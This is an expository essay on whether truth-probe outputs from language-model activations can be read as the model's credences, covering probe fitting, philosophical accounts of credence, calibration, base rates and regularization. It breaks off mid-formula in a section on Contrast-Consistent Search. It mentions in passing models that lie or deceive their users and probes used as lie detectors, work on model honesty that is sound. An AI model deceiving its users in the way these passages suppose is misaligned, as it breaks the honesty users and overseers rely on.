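# Reading truth-probe outputs as a language model's degrees of belief

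## Language models, activations and truth probes

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input while the model processes a statement, and returns a number between 0 and 1. A number near 1 classifies the statement as true and a number near 0 as false. Suppose a researcher runs the sentence "Oslo is in Norway" through a model and the probe returns 0.83. This number resembles what philosophers call a credence, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Read as a credence, it would mean that the model is 83% sure that Oslo is in Norway.

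Oslo is entirely in Norway, so the 0.83 doesn't describe Oslo's location. It may describe how sure the model is. Or it may only describe how the model's internal states line up with true and false sentences, in that about 83% of the statements that leave the model in a state like this one are true. That claim could be correct even if the model had no beliefs, just as a blood sample can indicate an 83% chance of anaemia although blood has no beliefs.

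### From text to activations

The models in question are decoder-only transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and most other chatbots. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain the design with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Two things happen at each layer: a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms each token's vector on its own. Both results go on top of what was there before. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step from one layer to the next as

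$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the running vector for one token after layer $\ell$. That vector, for one token at one layer, is an activation. (Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.) After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. "Louisiana" should come out high and "banana" low. Software then picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the whole thing again.

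Even a small language model produces many numbers for a short sentence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. If "Oslo is in Norway." splits into five tokens, the layers produce 160 activations, or about 655,000 numbers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed this model at every depth in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*.

Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "Oslo" contains nothing about "Norway", and no activation before the end of the sentence can reflect whether the whole sentence is true. Poulis and colleagues, like most people in the field, therefore use the activation at the last token, usually the full stop.

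Developers first train a language model to raise the probability of whatever token actually came next in a large body of text, then tune it towards answers that people rate highly. Neither stage explicitly trains the model to distinguish true statements from false ones, but Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that doing so helps with prediction. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is rather likely to go on to explain that this is an old misconception, which is not likely after the true version. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer toy transformer to test whether this benefit to prediction is enough for a model to learn the distinction. In their training data, true statements appeared alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false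 ones. The toy model memorized the individual facts within a few steps and much later learned to separate true from false, which lowered its errors on the tokens that followed. Experiments on pretrained models fitted the same pattern. There is therefore at least one known way a text predictor could come to mark statements as true or false, though whether a given large model learned to do so in this way has to be measured.

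### What a probe receives and how researchers fit it

A probe is a separate model, much smaller than the language model, and its input is an activation, not the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare using a probe to inferring from a brain scan whether someone contemplating a claim believes it. The comparison is fair, and it also shows the difficulty, because a person reading the scan could often answer correctly by detecting something that merely correlates with belief, such as familiarity.

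To fit a truth probe, a researcher collects statements and labels each one true or false. Azaria and Mitchell generated many of theirs from tables. "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" comes from a single row, while "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" takes its number from another row. The researcher runs every statement through the language model, stores the activation at the last token in a chosen layer, and adjusts the probe until its outputs are close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on statements not used in the fitting. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black used only 800 true and 800 false statements to fit a probe on a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B.

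Fitting the probe does not change the language model, and the labels come from people. If the model has a fact wrong, the statement still has its correct label, and fitting pushes the probe towards that label. The training data therefore contains no examples of what the model believes.

Most current probes are linear. They multiply each number in the activation by a weight, add up the products and convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights form a vector, and true and false statements separate along its direction in activation space, called the truth direction. Subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones is a cruder method that often gives a usable truth direction too.

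A probe can classify its test sentences accurately while tracking something other than truth, so "truth direction" is an optimistic name. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and found that they separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes classified nearly all true negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", as false and nearly all false ones as true. This error disappeared in the middle layers.

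In early work, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a truth-like direction without labels by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. Their method was more accurate than the models' own answers by 4 percentage points on average. Azaria and Mitchell then used labelled statements to train a probe, which classified statements as true or false on topics absent from its training data with 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, showed that in larger models a direction fitted on one kind of statement often works on quite different kinds.

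Marks and Tegmark also tested the truth direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to an activation while the model runs and observing how the output changes. This is a stronger test than reading from the direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends steering as a check on probes, because if adding a direction changes the model's behaviour, the model evidently uses that direction. Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction to the model's activations for false translations of Spanish words, and measured how far the model moved from labelling them "FALSE" to labelling them "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. The best direction scored 0.85 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

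A direction they fitted to separate probable from improbable text that contained no facts scored 0.70. They suggest that truth and probability are correlated in the translation sentences. If so, steering showed that the direction affects the output but left it fairly unclear what the direction represents.

### Truth probes and correctness probes

Some probes in this literature are correctness probes, which predict whether the model's own answer is right rather than whether a given statement is true. If a model will answer "No" to the question "Is Oslo in Sweden?", a correctness probe applied to the question should return a high number, because that answer is right, while a truth probe applied to "Oslo is in Sweden" should return a low one.

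Correctness labels also differ from truth labels in that they depend on the model, so researchers have to collect them afresh for each one. "Oslo is in Norway" is true whichever model reads it, but one model may correctly answer a question that another gets wrong. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) collected correctness labels for six open models in *No Answer Needed*. They stored each model's activation at the last token of a question, before it had produced a word, then let it answer and checked the answer. Using trivia questions, they found the direction between the average activation before a right answer and the average before a wrong one. This direction also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, and did so better than the confidence the models gave when asked. It failed on school mathematics problems. Where models answered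 "I don't know" unprompted, those responses correlated strongly with the score along this direction, which led the team to suggest that it captures a kind of confidence.

Other correctness probes assess an answer after the model has generated it. The probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) maps features of one answer to the probability that it is correct. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) used such a probe to choose among 30 answers a model had generated to the same question. This helped most where the model had shown no preference for generating the right answer.

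A correctness score of 0.6 on "In which country is Hungerford?" rates the model's chance of answering the question correctly. It is not a score of 0.6 for "Hungerford is in England" or any other particular proposition, so these results do not directly establish the model's credences. Scoring a proposition requires a truth probe, or at least the model's answer.

### Four numbers

Credence comes in degrees, unlike outright belief, which a person either has or lacks. Two people may both believe that the train leaves at nine but differ in credence, because one would bet a week's wages on it and the other wants to check the timetable again. On a common view named after John Locke, to believe something is to have a credence in it above some threshold.

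*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to probes. Its probe classifies statements as true, false or neither, and the paper treats those classified as true as the model's beliefs. The threshold is the lowest "true" score among these statements. The paper states that this threshold applies only to one model, one subject area and one probe. Because the same probe supplies both the beliefs and the scores, the fit between them is not independent evidence that the scores are credences.

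Four numbers are now in play, and a reader could mistake any of them for any other. For "Oslo is in Norway" they might look like this (the figures are invented):

1. The probe score, 0.83. A classifier outside the model computes it from an activation.
2. The token probability, 0.97. Someone asks the model whether the statement is true and reads off the probability that the last layer gives to "True" or "Yes" as the next token.
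3. The verbalized confidence, 0.95. Someone asks the model how sure it is, and it writes "95%".
4. The credence. This is the model's own degree of belief, if it has one. Nobody can read it off directly, and the other three are candidates for measuring it.

The token probability is also easy to confuse with the probability of the sentence's own words. Marks and Tegmark note that LLaMA-2-70B, given "The city of Paris is not in", ranks "France" above every other country because Paris and France so often occur together. The log probability of the text correlates with truth at −0.63 across such negated sentences, and at +0.85 across the same sentences without "not".

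A probe's output and the model's own output can differ in ways that bear directly on belief. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared methods on *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. It scored how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods that use the model's output scored 0.44 to 0.64, and probes scored 0.80 to 0.94. On ordinary question sets, the gap nearly disappeared. The paper attributes the gap on *TruthfulQA* to the model confidently asserting the misconception, so that its output reflects "the belief rather than its correctness". If that is right, the probe does better on these questions because it tracks the truth where the model's belief is false, and so it is a worse guide than the output to what the model believes.

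*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about a case from many of its responses, then measured how much of that belief's predictive power could be recovered from verbalized confidence, a single probability stated by the model. For the best models, verbalized confidence recovered over 90%. It recovered significantly less for weak models, whose inferred beliefs were also less coherently related to their actions.

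### Sorting statements and predicting the model

For many purposes it doesn't matter whether the 0.83 is a credence. Azaria and Mitchell wanted to flag false sentences in a chatbot's output, and for that it is enough that true statements tend to score higher than false ones. A credence would also help predict what the model will choose when the outcome depends on whether the statement is true, and how far it will shift in response to new evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can measure people's credences by offering them bets, or by paying them for forecasts in a way that rewards honest reports. Money doesn't motivate a language model, which is a large part of why they propose to examine its internals.

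Role-play experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues show how much it matters whether probe outputs are read as degrees of belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, then scored claims that the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Ordinary fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the claims' scores by 0.05. When the researchers presented such a claim as the model's own answer and then objected that many experts disagree, the model stood by it 14% of the time. A more thorough method, which also trained the model on self-descriptions written in character, raised the scores by 0.124, and the model stood by the claims 62% of the time.

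If the probe score is read as a credence, it implies that the second model is mostly acting, defending claims it still considers false or nearly false. The score can also be read as a classifier's output, in which case the model's beliefs may have changed a good deal and the probe may detect only part of the change. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as an operational shorthand and grant that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

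## What would make an internal number a credence

Whether the role-playing Llama was pretending or had changed its mind depends on whether its probe score was a credence. Philosophers and decision theorists mostly identify credences by what they do, so to count as one, a probe score would have to do the same things, or at least measure something that does.

### What credences do

A credence combines with preferences to produce a choice. Suppose a driver has a credence of 0.3 that the direct road is flooded. If the road is clear, it saves her 20 minutes over the long way round, and if it is flooded she loses 60. Her expected saving on the direct road is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60 = −4 minutes, so she should go the long way round. At a credence of 0.2 the same sum comes to +4, and she should risk it. In general, decision theorists define the expected utility of an act $a$ as

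$$EU(a) = \sum_s c(s)\,u(a,s)$$

where $s$ runs over the ways the world might be, $c(s)$ is the agent's credence in each, and $u(a,s)$ is how much she values the result of doing $a$ in that case. The credence predicts nothing without the preferences. A driver who would love to photograph a flood may take the direct road precisely because she thinks it is under water.

Credences also obey the probability axioms, at least roughly. They lie between 0 and 1, certainties get 1, and when $P$ and $Q$ cannot both be true, the credence in "$P$ or $Q$" is the sum of the credences in $P$ and in $Q$. A driver with a credence of 0.3 that the road is flooded should therefore have a credence of 0.7 that it isn't.

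Finally, credences change with evidence. The standard rule, conditionalization, sets the new credence in $P$ after learning $E$ equal to the old credence in $P$ given $E$:

$$c_{\text{new}}(P) = c_{\text{old}}(P \mid E) = \frac{c_{\text{old}}(P \text{ and } E)}{c_{\text{old}}(E)}$$

Say the driver began with a credence of 0.4 that it rained heavily overnight, and 0.24 that it rained heavily and the road flooded. When she hears on the radio that it did rain heavily, her credence in a flooded road should rise from 0.3 to 0.24/0.4 = 0.6.

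### Working back from choices to credences

In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey ran this kind of calculation backwards, from the choice to the credence. He imagined walking along a road that he thinks is probably the right one, and seeing someone across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is of the road, the less far he will go to check. Let $r$ be the value of arriving at the right place, $w$ the value of arriving at the wrong one, and $f(d)$ the cost of walking a distance $d$ to ask. If $d$ is the farthest he would go, asking and carrying on are worth the same to him:

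$$r - f(d) = p\,r + (1-p)\,w \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - \frac{f(d)}{r-w}$$

If the right destination is worth 100 units more to a traveler than the wrong one, and he would give up at most 20 units on a detour to check the way, his credence that he is on the right road is 0.8.

Ramsey thought betting odds were a sound measure of credence but an inexact one, because an extra pound is worth less to someone who already has many and because some people enjoy gambling. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and defined a person's credence by the bets they would accept. This let him argue that a bookmaker could make a guaranteed profit from anyone whose credences broke the probability axioms.

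The statistician Leonard Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that credences can be derived from choices of any kind. If a person's preferences among acts meet certain conditions (for example, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C), then exactly one set of credences represents her as maximizing expected utility. In Richard Jeffrey's version, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), people have both preferences among propositions and credences in them, and their preferences are usually compatible with several sets of credences.

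Even Savage's result holds only if expected utility is the right way to combine credences with preferences. If we replace every credence $c$ with $1 + 9c$, so that the numbers run from 1 to 10, and change the rule so that it first subtracts 1 and divides by 9, the predicted choices stay the same. So choices alone don't show that anyone has a number between 0 and 1 in their head. This makes interpreting a probe's output a little easier, because a model with a credence of 0.83 wouldn't need to store 0.83. It could store a number on a scale from −5 to 5, as long as the rest of the computation used that number in the right way.

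Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek reviewed these accounts in "What are degrees of belief?" (2007) and concluded that none of them works. Someone who had stopped caring about anything would have no preferences and accept no bets, but could still think rain more likely than snow. Offering a bet can also change the degree of belief it is meant to measure, since a runner who has just staked £100 on finishing a marathon has a new reason to finish it. Eriksson and Hájek recommend treating "degree of belief" as a basic concept rather than defining it in terms of behaviour. If they are right, a language model with no preferences might still have credences, but a probe score could be checked only against a list of things that credences do, not against a definition.

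### An internal state or a summary of behaviour

On a representational account, a credence is an internal state that produces the agent's behaviour. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, call this view mentalism and contrast it with the behaviourism common in economics, where credences are formal constructs that the theorist derives from choices.

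Interpretationism is close to behaviourism. As *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* sets it out, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if an observer can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. On this view, a credence of 0.8 is somewhat like a country's inflation rate, which is real but is a summary of thousands of prices and not itself one of them.

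A probe could find a credence itself if credences are internal states and the probe reads the activations that drive the model's behaviour. If credences are summaries of behaviour, a probe could find at most a correlate. Its output might track the credence closely, but wherever the output and the behaviour disagreed, the behaviour would determine the credence.

Suppose a probe returns 0.2 for a claim that a model asserts, bets on and plans around. On the representational account, the model may still disbelieve the claim, and some other part of the computation produces the behaviour. An interpretationist would say that the model believes the claim and that the probe is measuring something else. Assertion alone wouldn't be enough, since liars assert things they don't believe. Attributing the belief to the model has to help predict what it does across many situations, including those in which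 it has nothing to gain from pretending.

On a representational view, showing that a probe score is a credence requires experiments on the model's internals, because a state that merely accompanies the behaviour doesn't qualify. An interpretationist would only need to show that the score agrees with the credence inferred from behaviour, in settings unlike those used to develop the probe.

### Why look inside a model

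Herrmann and Levinstein grant that many accounts of belief don't need an internal representation at all. They look for one partly because researchers can't pay a model for honest forecasts, as they can a person. Under one such scheme, a forecaster who announces a credence of $x$ receives $1 - (1-x)^2$ dollars if the statement turns out true and $1 - x^2$ if it turns out false. If her real credence is $p$, she can expect to receive

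$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-x^2] = 1 - p(1-p) - (x-p)^2$$

which is highest when $x = p$. With a real credence of 0.7, she expects 79 cents if she announces 0.7 and only 70 if she claims to be certain. This is the Brier score, and a scoring rule with this property, that the honest report is the best one in expectation, is called strictly proper.

It isn't clear that a language model has preferences of any kind, and Herrmann and Levinstein argued in 2024 that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, since they only produced text and did no long-term planning. That argument is weaker now that *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* has found the choices of the most capable models orderly enough to infer degrees of belief from them. The other half of their case still stands, because researchers who have a model's weights can read or change any activation and restart from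 exactly the same state as often as they like, which no psychologist can do with a person.

### Four requirements for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein give four requirements that a belief-like internal representation should meet: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They want the representation to play the role of belief inside the model and to be helpful to people studying the model. Some of the requirements are motivated more by the second aim than the first.

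Accuracy requires the values a probe reads off to be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Credences should be accurate under a strictly proper scoring rule. Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs so well. If the representation had nothing to do with the model's successes, there would be little point in calling it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that requiring reasonable beliefs instead might be philosophically neater, because a model trained only on falsehoods could reason impeccably and be wrong about everything. But it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet, and much easier to check whether it gets simple facts right, such as that Paris is in France.

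Herrmann and Levinstein compare fitting a probe to settled, uncontroversial claims to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, rather than disputed ones, such as monetary policy. But most settled claims are also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so a probe fitted to them could be tracking either of those properties instead of truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, and the accuracy of probes like Azaria and Mitchell's fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

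A strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to announce her real credence, because she chooses what to announce. A probe has no credence of its own to report, so a good Brier score shows only that its outputs are accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest in a footnote that researchers could also test probes on claims about which the model couldn't have a reasonable opinion, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A credence in that claim should be close to 0.5. This test is useful because a probe that is excellent at sorting known facts might return almost any value for such a claim.

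Coherence has a logical and a semantic part. The values should approximately obey the probability axioms, and they should not change when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "The dog is to the left of the cup". The method must also work on compound sentences. If it gives values for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should give one for the two joined by "and". Researchers can test all this without knowing whether the sentences are true. For example, the credences that the number of stars is even and that it is odd should add up to 1, whichever is true. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many properties other than the model's belief have the same logical structure, including truth in some imaginary world, so a probe could be coherent and still measure something other than belief.

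Uniformity means that one method of decoding should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. If the model stored truth along the same line for two subjects but with the true and false ends swapped, that would count as two methods. A uniform representation would allow researchers to read a model's beliefs on questions that nobody can yet answer. But of all the requirements, uniformity is the hardest to justify as part of what a credence is, because a model could use a different code for truth in each subject and might behave just as sensibly. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this and call uniformity pragmatic. On their account, such a model would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation, and better decoding techniques might later find one scheme that covers the separate codes.

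Use is the requirement closest to the functional role of credence. The model should use the representation, along with whatever else it has computed, to determine its output. Herrmann and Levinstein give a hypothetical example. A model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain picks the umbrella. A researcher then shifts its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief about umbrellas.

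Tests of this kind are harder for belief than for grammar. If a researcher changes the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should clearly change from "are" to "is". Nobody knows in such detail how a model should respond to a changed belief, because that depends on the model's goals. True beliefs would help both an honest model and one trying to deceive its user, but the two would write very different things.

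Herrmann and Levinstein say that a representation meets these requirements by degrees, and that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to treat it as belief-like. This is sensible, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, but it means that no particular score on any test makes a number a credence. They leave out how credences change with evidence. Philosophers agree less about how beliefs should fit together over time than at one moment, and in 2024 there were no sophisticated attempts to follow a model's beliefs over time with probes.

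### Whether models have credences at all

A representation could meet all four requirements without being a credence. A model that tagged each sentence only as true or false, and used the tags sensibly, would have beliefs but no degrees of belief. Keeling and Street ask specifically about degrees and defend three claims.

Keeling and Street's semantic claim is that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. In "the model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*", the proposition is about a film director, not about which token comes next. This counts against reading the sentence as shorthand for a statement about next-token probabilities. Keeling and Street also cite researchers who say they want honest models, and who worry that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. They use this as evidence against the view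 that researchers only want well-calibrated numbers, whatever the source, because the worry makes sense only if the model has a real credence that the imitation could misreport.

The claim allows for exceptions, such as Sturgeon and colleagues' operational use of "belief". Keeling and Street also argued that scientists couldn't have the behaviourist sense in mind, because they would then be collecting evidence of consistent choices. But *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* collects roughly that kind of evidence.

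Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, though this is unproven. They set aside what models say about their own confidence, because training teaches models to imitate people who talk about theirs. They consider a model's abilities more promising evidence. A model that can navigate a simulated environment using commands such as "move left", and then describe the layout, may well have internal states that amount to degrees of confidence about where things are. But it may instead be relying on statistical patterns in language, and showing that credences explain the ability better would take further work.

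Probes give some support for attributing credences to a model, because a probe can predict truth values from activations only if the activations contain information about them. Keeling and Street give two reasons why this information might not amount to credence. First, it might belong to an attitude other than belief. If a model somehow wanted propositions to be true, and wanted the true ones more strongly, a probe could separate true from false by detecting the strength of the desire. Second, the model might have a belief-like state that doesn't come in degrees. A probe output of 0.83 wouldn't show that the state has degrees, because a logistic classifier returns numbers between 0 and 1 whatever its input.

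Keeling and Street's epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, current techniques may fail to track them. The techniques they consider are stated confidence, the consistency of repeated answers, and token probabilities, which are probabilities of words rather than propositions. They argue in part that users can change some of these numbers without changing the model. For example, the temperature setting controls how random the choice of each token is, so adjusting it changes how often the model repeats an answer. But the model's credences, if it has any, should be fixed by its weights and the text it is given. This part of their paper doesn't cover probes, but probes have the same problem, because a probe's score depends on which statements the researcher used to fit it and which layer it reads.

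### Tests for a probe score

The functional role of credence, the four requirements and the doubts about degrees lead to these tests:

1. When the model is mistaken about something, the score should follow the model's mistake and not the facts.
2. The score should bear an intelligible relation to the model's token probabilities and stated confidence, and there should be some explanation where they part.
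3. A statement that scores 0.9 should be one that the model is surer of than a statement that scores 0.6.
4. A score near 0.5 should mean that the model is undecided, as opposed to having no information or failing to recognize the statement as a factual claim.
5. Equally good probes, fitted on different statements or at different layers, should return about the same number for the same proposition.
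6. Scores for logically related statements should come close to obeying the probability axioms.
7. The model should use the state that the probe reads when it answers and makes choices, so that changing the state changes the behaviour in the way a changed belief would.
8. New evidence should move the score in the right direction and by roughly the right amount.

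## How a probe produces its number

All eight tests concern a number produced by a short calculation on an activation. Some inputs to that calculation are unrelated to the language model.

### From activation to probability

A linear probe combines an activation $h$ with its weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to get a score, then puts the score through the logistic function:

$$s = w \cdot h + b \qquad\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

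A score of 0 gives $p = 0.5$, 1.6 gives 0.83, and −1.6 gives 0.17. Solving the second equation for $s$ gives $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the score is the log-odds of $p$. Adding a constant to every score multiplies all the odds by the same factor. Doubling every score squares the odds, which turns 0.83 into 0.96 and 0.17 into 0.04.

### Log loss and frequencies

Fitting a logistic probe means choosing $w$ and $b$, usually to minimize log loss. The loss for an output $p$ is $-\ln p$ if the statement is true and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is false. An output of 0.83 therefore gives a loss of 0.19 for a true statement and 1.77 for a false one.

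Suppose 100 training statements leave the model in almost the same state, and 83 of them are true. Their scores will be almost the same too, so the probe has to give them all roughly the same $p$. The average loss over the group is

$$L(p) = -0.83\ln p - 0.17\ln(1-p)$$

and its slope, $-\frac{0.83}{p} + \frac{0.17}{1-p}$, is zero at $p = 0.83$. The loss there is 0.46, compared with 0.55 at $p = 0.95$ and 0.50 at $p = 0.70$. Minimizing log loss therefore pulls $p$ towards the frequency of "true" among training statements with similar activations.

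Log loss, like the Brier score, is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster minimizes expected loss only by reporting their actual credence. When a probe is fitted, however, the frequency of the label "true" takes the place of the forecaster's credence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that the loss penalizes only the probe, not the language model. Fitting would not correct a probe whose outputs matched the label frequencies but not the model's credences.

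A linear probe has only the parameters $w$ and $b$, so it can't adjust $p$ separately for every group of similar activations. But at the minimum of the loss, its average output on the training set exactly equals the share of training statements that are true. This is because the derivative of the total loss with respect to $b$ is the sum of $p_i - y_i$ over the training statements, where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and this sum is zero at the minimum.

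### Base rates

The share of true statements in a probe's training data is usually about half. Azaria and Mitchell's statements were roughly balanced between true and false, and Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets. A probe fitted on such data has a base rate of 50% built into $b$.

Suppose the probe returns 0.70 for a statement, and someone is using it on a batch in which only 10% of the statements are true. The batch might pair each city with ten countries, one of them right. If the true statements in the batch otherwise resemble the true ones in the training set, and the false ones resemble the false ones, Bayes' theorem gives the corrected odds:

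$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.26 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p = \frac{0.26}{1.26} \approx 0.21$$

Counting statements gives the same answer. Suppose 7% of true statements and 3% of false ones leave the model in a state like this one. Among 500 true and 500 false training statements, 35 true and 15 false ones do so, and 70% of those 50 are true. Among 100 true and 900 false statements, 7 true and 27 false ones do so, and 21% of those 34 are true. In the score, the correction subtracts $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, from $b$ and does not change $w$.

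If the researcher runs each statement separately, the language model computes the same activation for "Oslo is in Norway" in either batch, so any credence the activation encodes must also be the same. But 0.70 is the right frequency for one batch and 0.21 for the other. At most one of these numbers can be the model's credence, and the fitting gives no reason to favour either.

A new batch will often differ in subject and wording as well as in base rate. Researchers commonly summarize the resulting mismatch with expected calibration error, the average gap between a probe's outputs and the observed frequencies.

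### Regularization and the size of the training set

An activation has thousands of numbers, and many training sets have fewer statements than that. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any 4,097 points into any two groups, unless the points all lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions. A probe can then get every training statement right, whatever the labels are. The example of the 100 similar statements left out this possibility by assuming that true and false statements can leave the model in nearly the same state.

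When the true and false training statements are linearly separable, log loss has no minimum. Doubling a separating $w$ and $b$ moves every output closer to its label and lowers the loss, as does each further doubling. Marks and Tegmark note that logistic regression on separable data converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from the nearest statements on both sides. The direction of $w$ therefore converges, but its length keeps growing, which pushes all the outputs towards 0 or 1.

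Researchers prevent this by stopping the fitting early or by adding a penalty for large weights, which is called regularization. A common version minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \text{loss}_i$$

where the researcher chooses $C$. A small $C$ makes the penalty matter more and shrinks the scores. Because the second term is a sum over the training statements, adding statements stretches them.

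An artificial one-dimensional case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every true statement has an activation of +1 and every false one −1, with equal numbers of each, and $C$ is 1. By symmetry $b$ is 0, and with $n$ training statements the best weight satisfies $w(1+e^{w}) = n$. For a true statement, whose activation is always +1, the fitted probe returns 0.84 if $n$ is 10, 0.97 if $n$ is 100 and 0.995 if $n$ is 1,000. The observed frequency of truth at +1 is 100% in all three cases, and only the penalty keeps the probe's output lower. With ten statements, raising $C$ to 100 would also give 0.995.

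### Probes that return no probability

Some probes find a boundary without estimating frequencies. Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe uses the cruder method of subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, which gives the direction $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. They see an advantage over logistic regression, which can tilt away from the truth direction when another feature that partly overlaps with it also varies in the data. They get a number between 0 and 1 by putting $\theta \cdot h$ through the logistic function, which they call "a reasonable first pass".

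The resulting number depends on the length of $\theta$, and no step has checked that length against any frequency. Marks and Tegmark leave the length unchanged, while *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* rescales the vector to length 1. Suppose the two averages are 4 units apart and the boundary lies halfway between them, where *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also puts it. An activation exactly at the average for true statements then scores 4 × 2 = 8 with the original vector and 2 with the rescaled one. The logistic function turns these scores into 0.9997 and 0.88, although both versions classify every statement the same way.

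Marks and Tegmark also give a version that corrects for how the activations vary around their averages, which makes it equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method. Its score, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, is a log-odds if half the statements are true and the activations for true and false statements each follow a bell-shaped distribution and vary around their averages in the same way. If these assumptions fail, the probability computed from the score may be wrong.

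A support-vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary with the widest margin. In its usual form, a true statement costs $\max(0, 1-s)$, so a score of 1 and a score of 10 both cost nothing. The fitting therefore does nothing to line the scores up with frequencies. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, accordingly added probabilities to their SVM probe afterwards by Platt scaling. This fits a second, very small logistic model with the score as its only input:

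$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(As+B)}}$$

The two constants $A$ and $B$ minimize log loss on labelled statements, preferably ones not used to fit the probe. Bao and colleagues used cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on part of the training data and scoring the rest. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* sets aside about 20% of its statements for a similar step with three classes.

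Isotonic regression is an alternative that doesn't assume an S-shaped curve. It fits the labels with a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Suppose the held-out statements fall into four equal groups, from lowest scores to highest, and 20%, 50%, 40% and 90% of them are true. The third group has higher scores than the second but fewer true statements, so isotonic regression merges the two and returns 0.45 for both. With few statements, this flexibility makes it more likely than an S-shaped curve to fit chance patterns in the sample.

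Either method can turn arbitrary scores into useful probabilities, but it uses the labels again to do so. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* says of its own outputs that calibration lets a reader interpret them as probabilities but doesn't establish that they are the model's credences.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues' method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses no truth labels during fitting, so one might hope that its outputs are closer to the model's own credences. It turns each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes." and "Are cats mammals? No." From each "Yes" activation it subtracts the average "Yes" activation, and it treats the "No" activations in the same way, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. The logistic formula then gives $p^+$ for the first text and $p^-$ for the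 second, and the fitting minimizes the average over all pairs of

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

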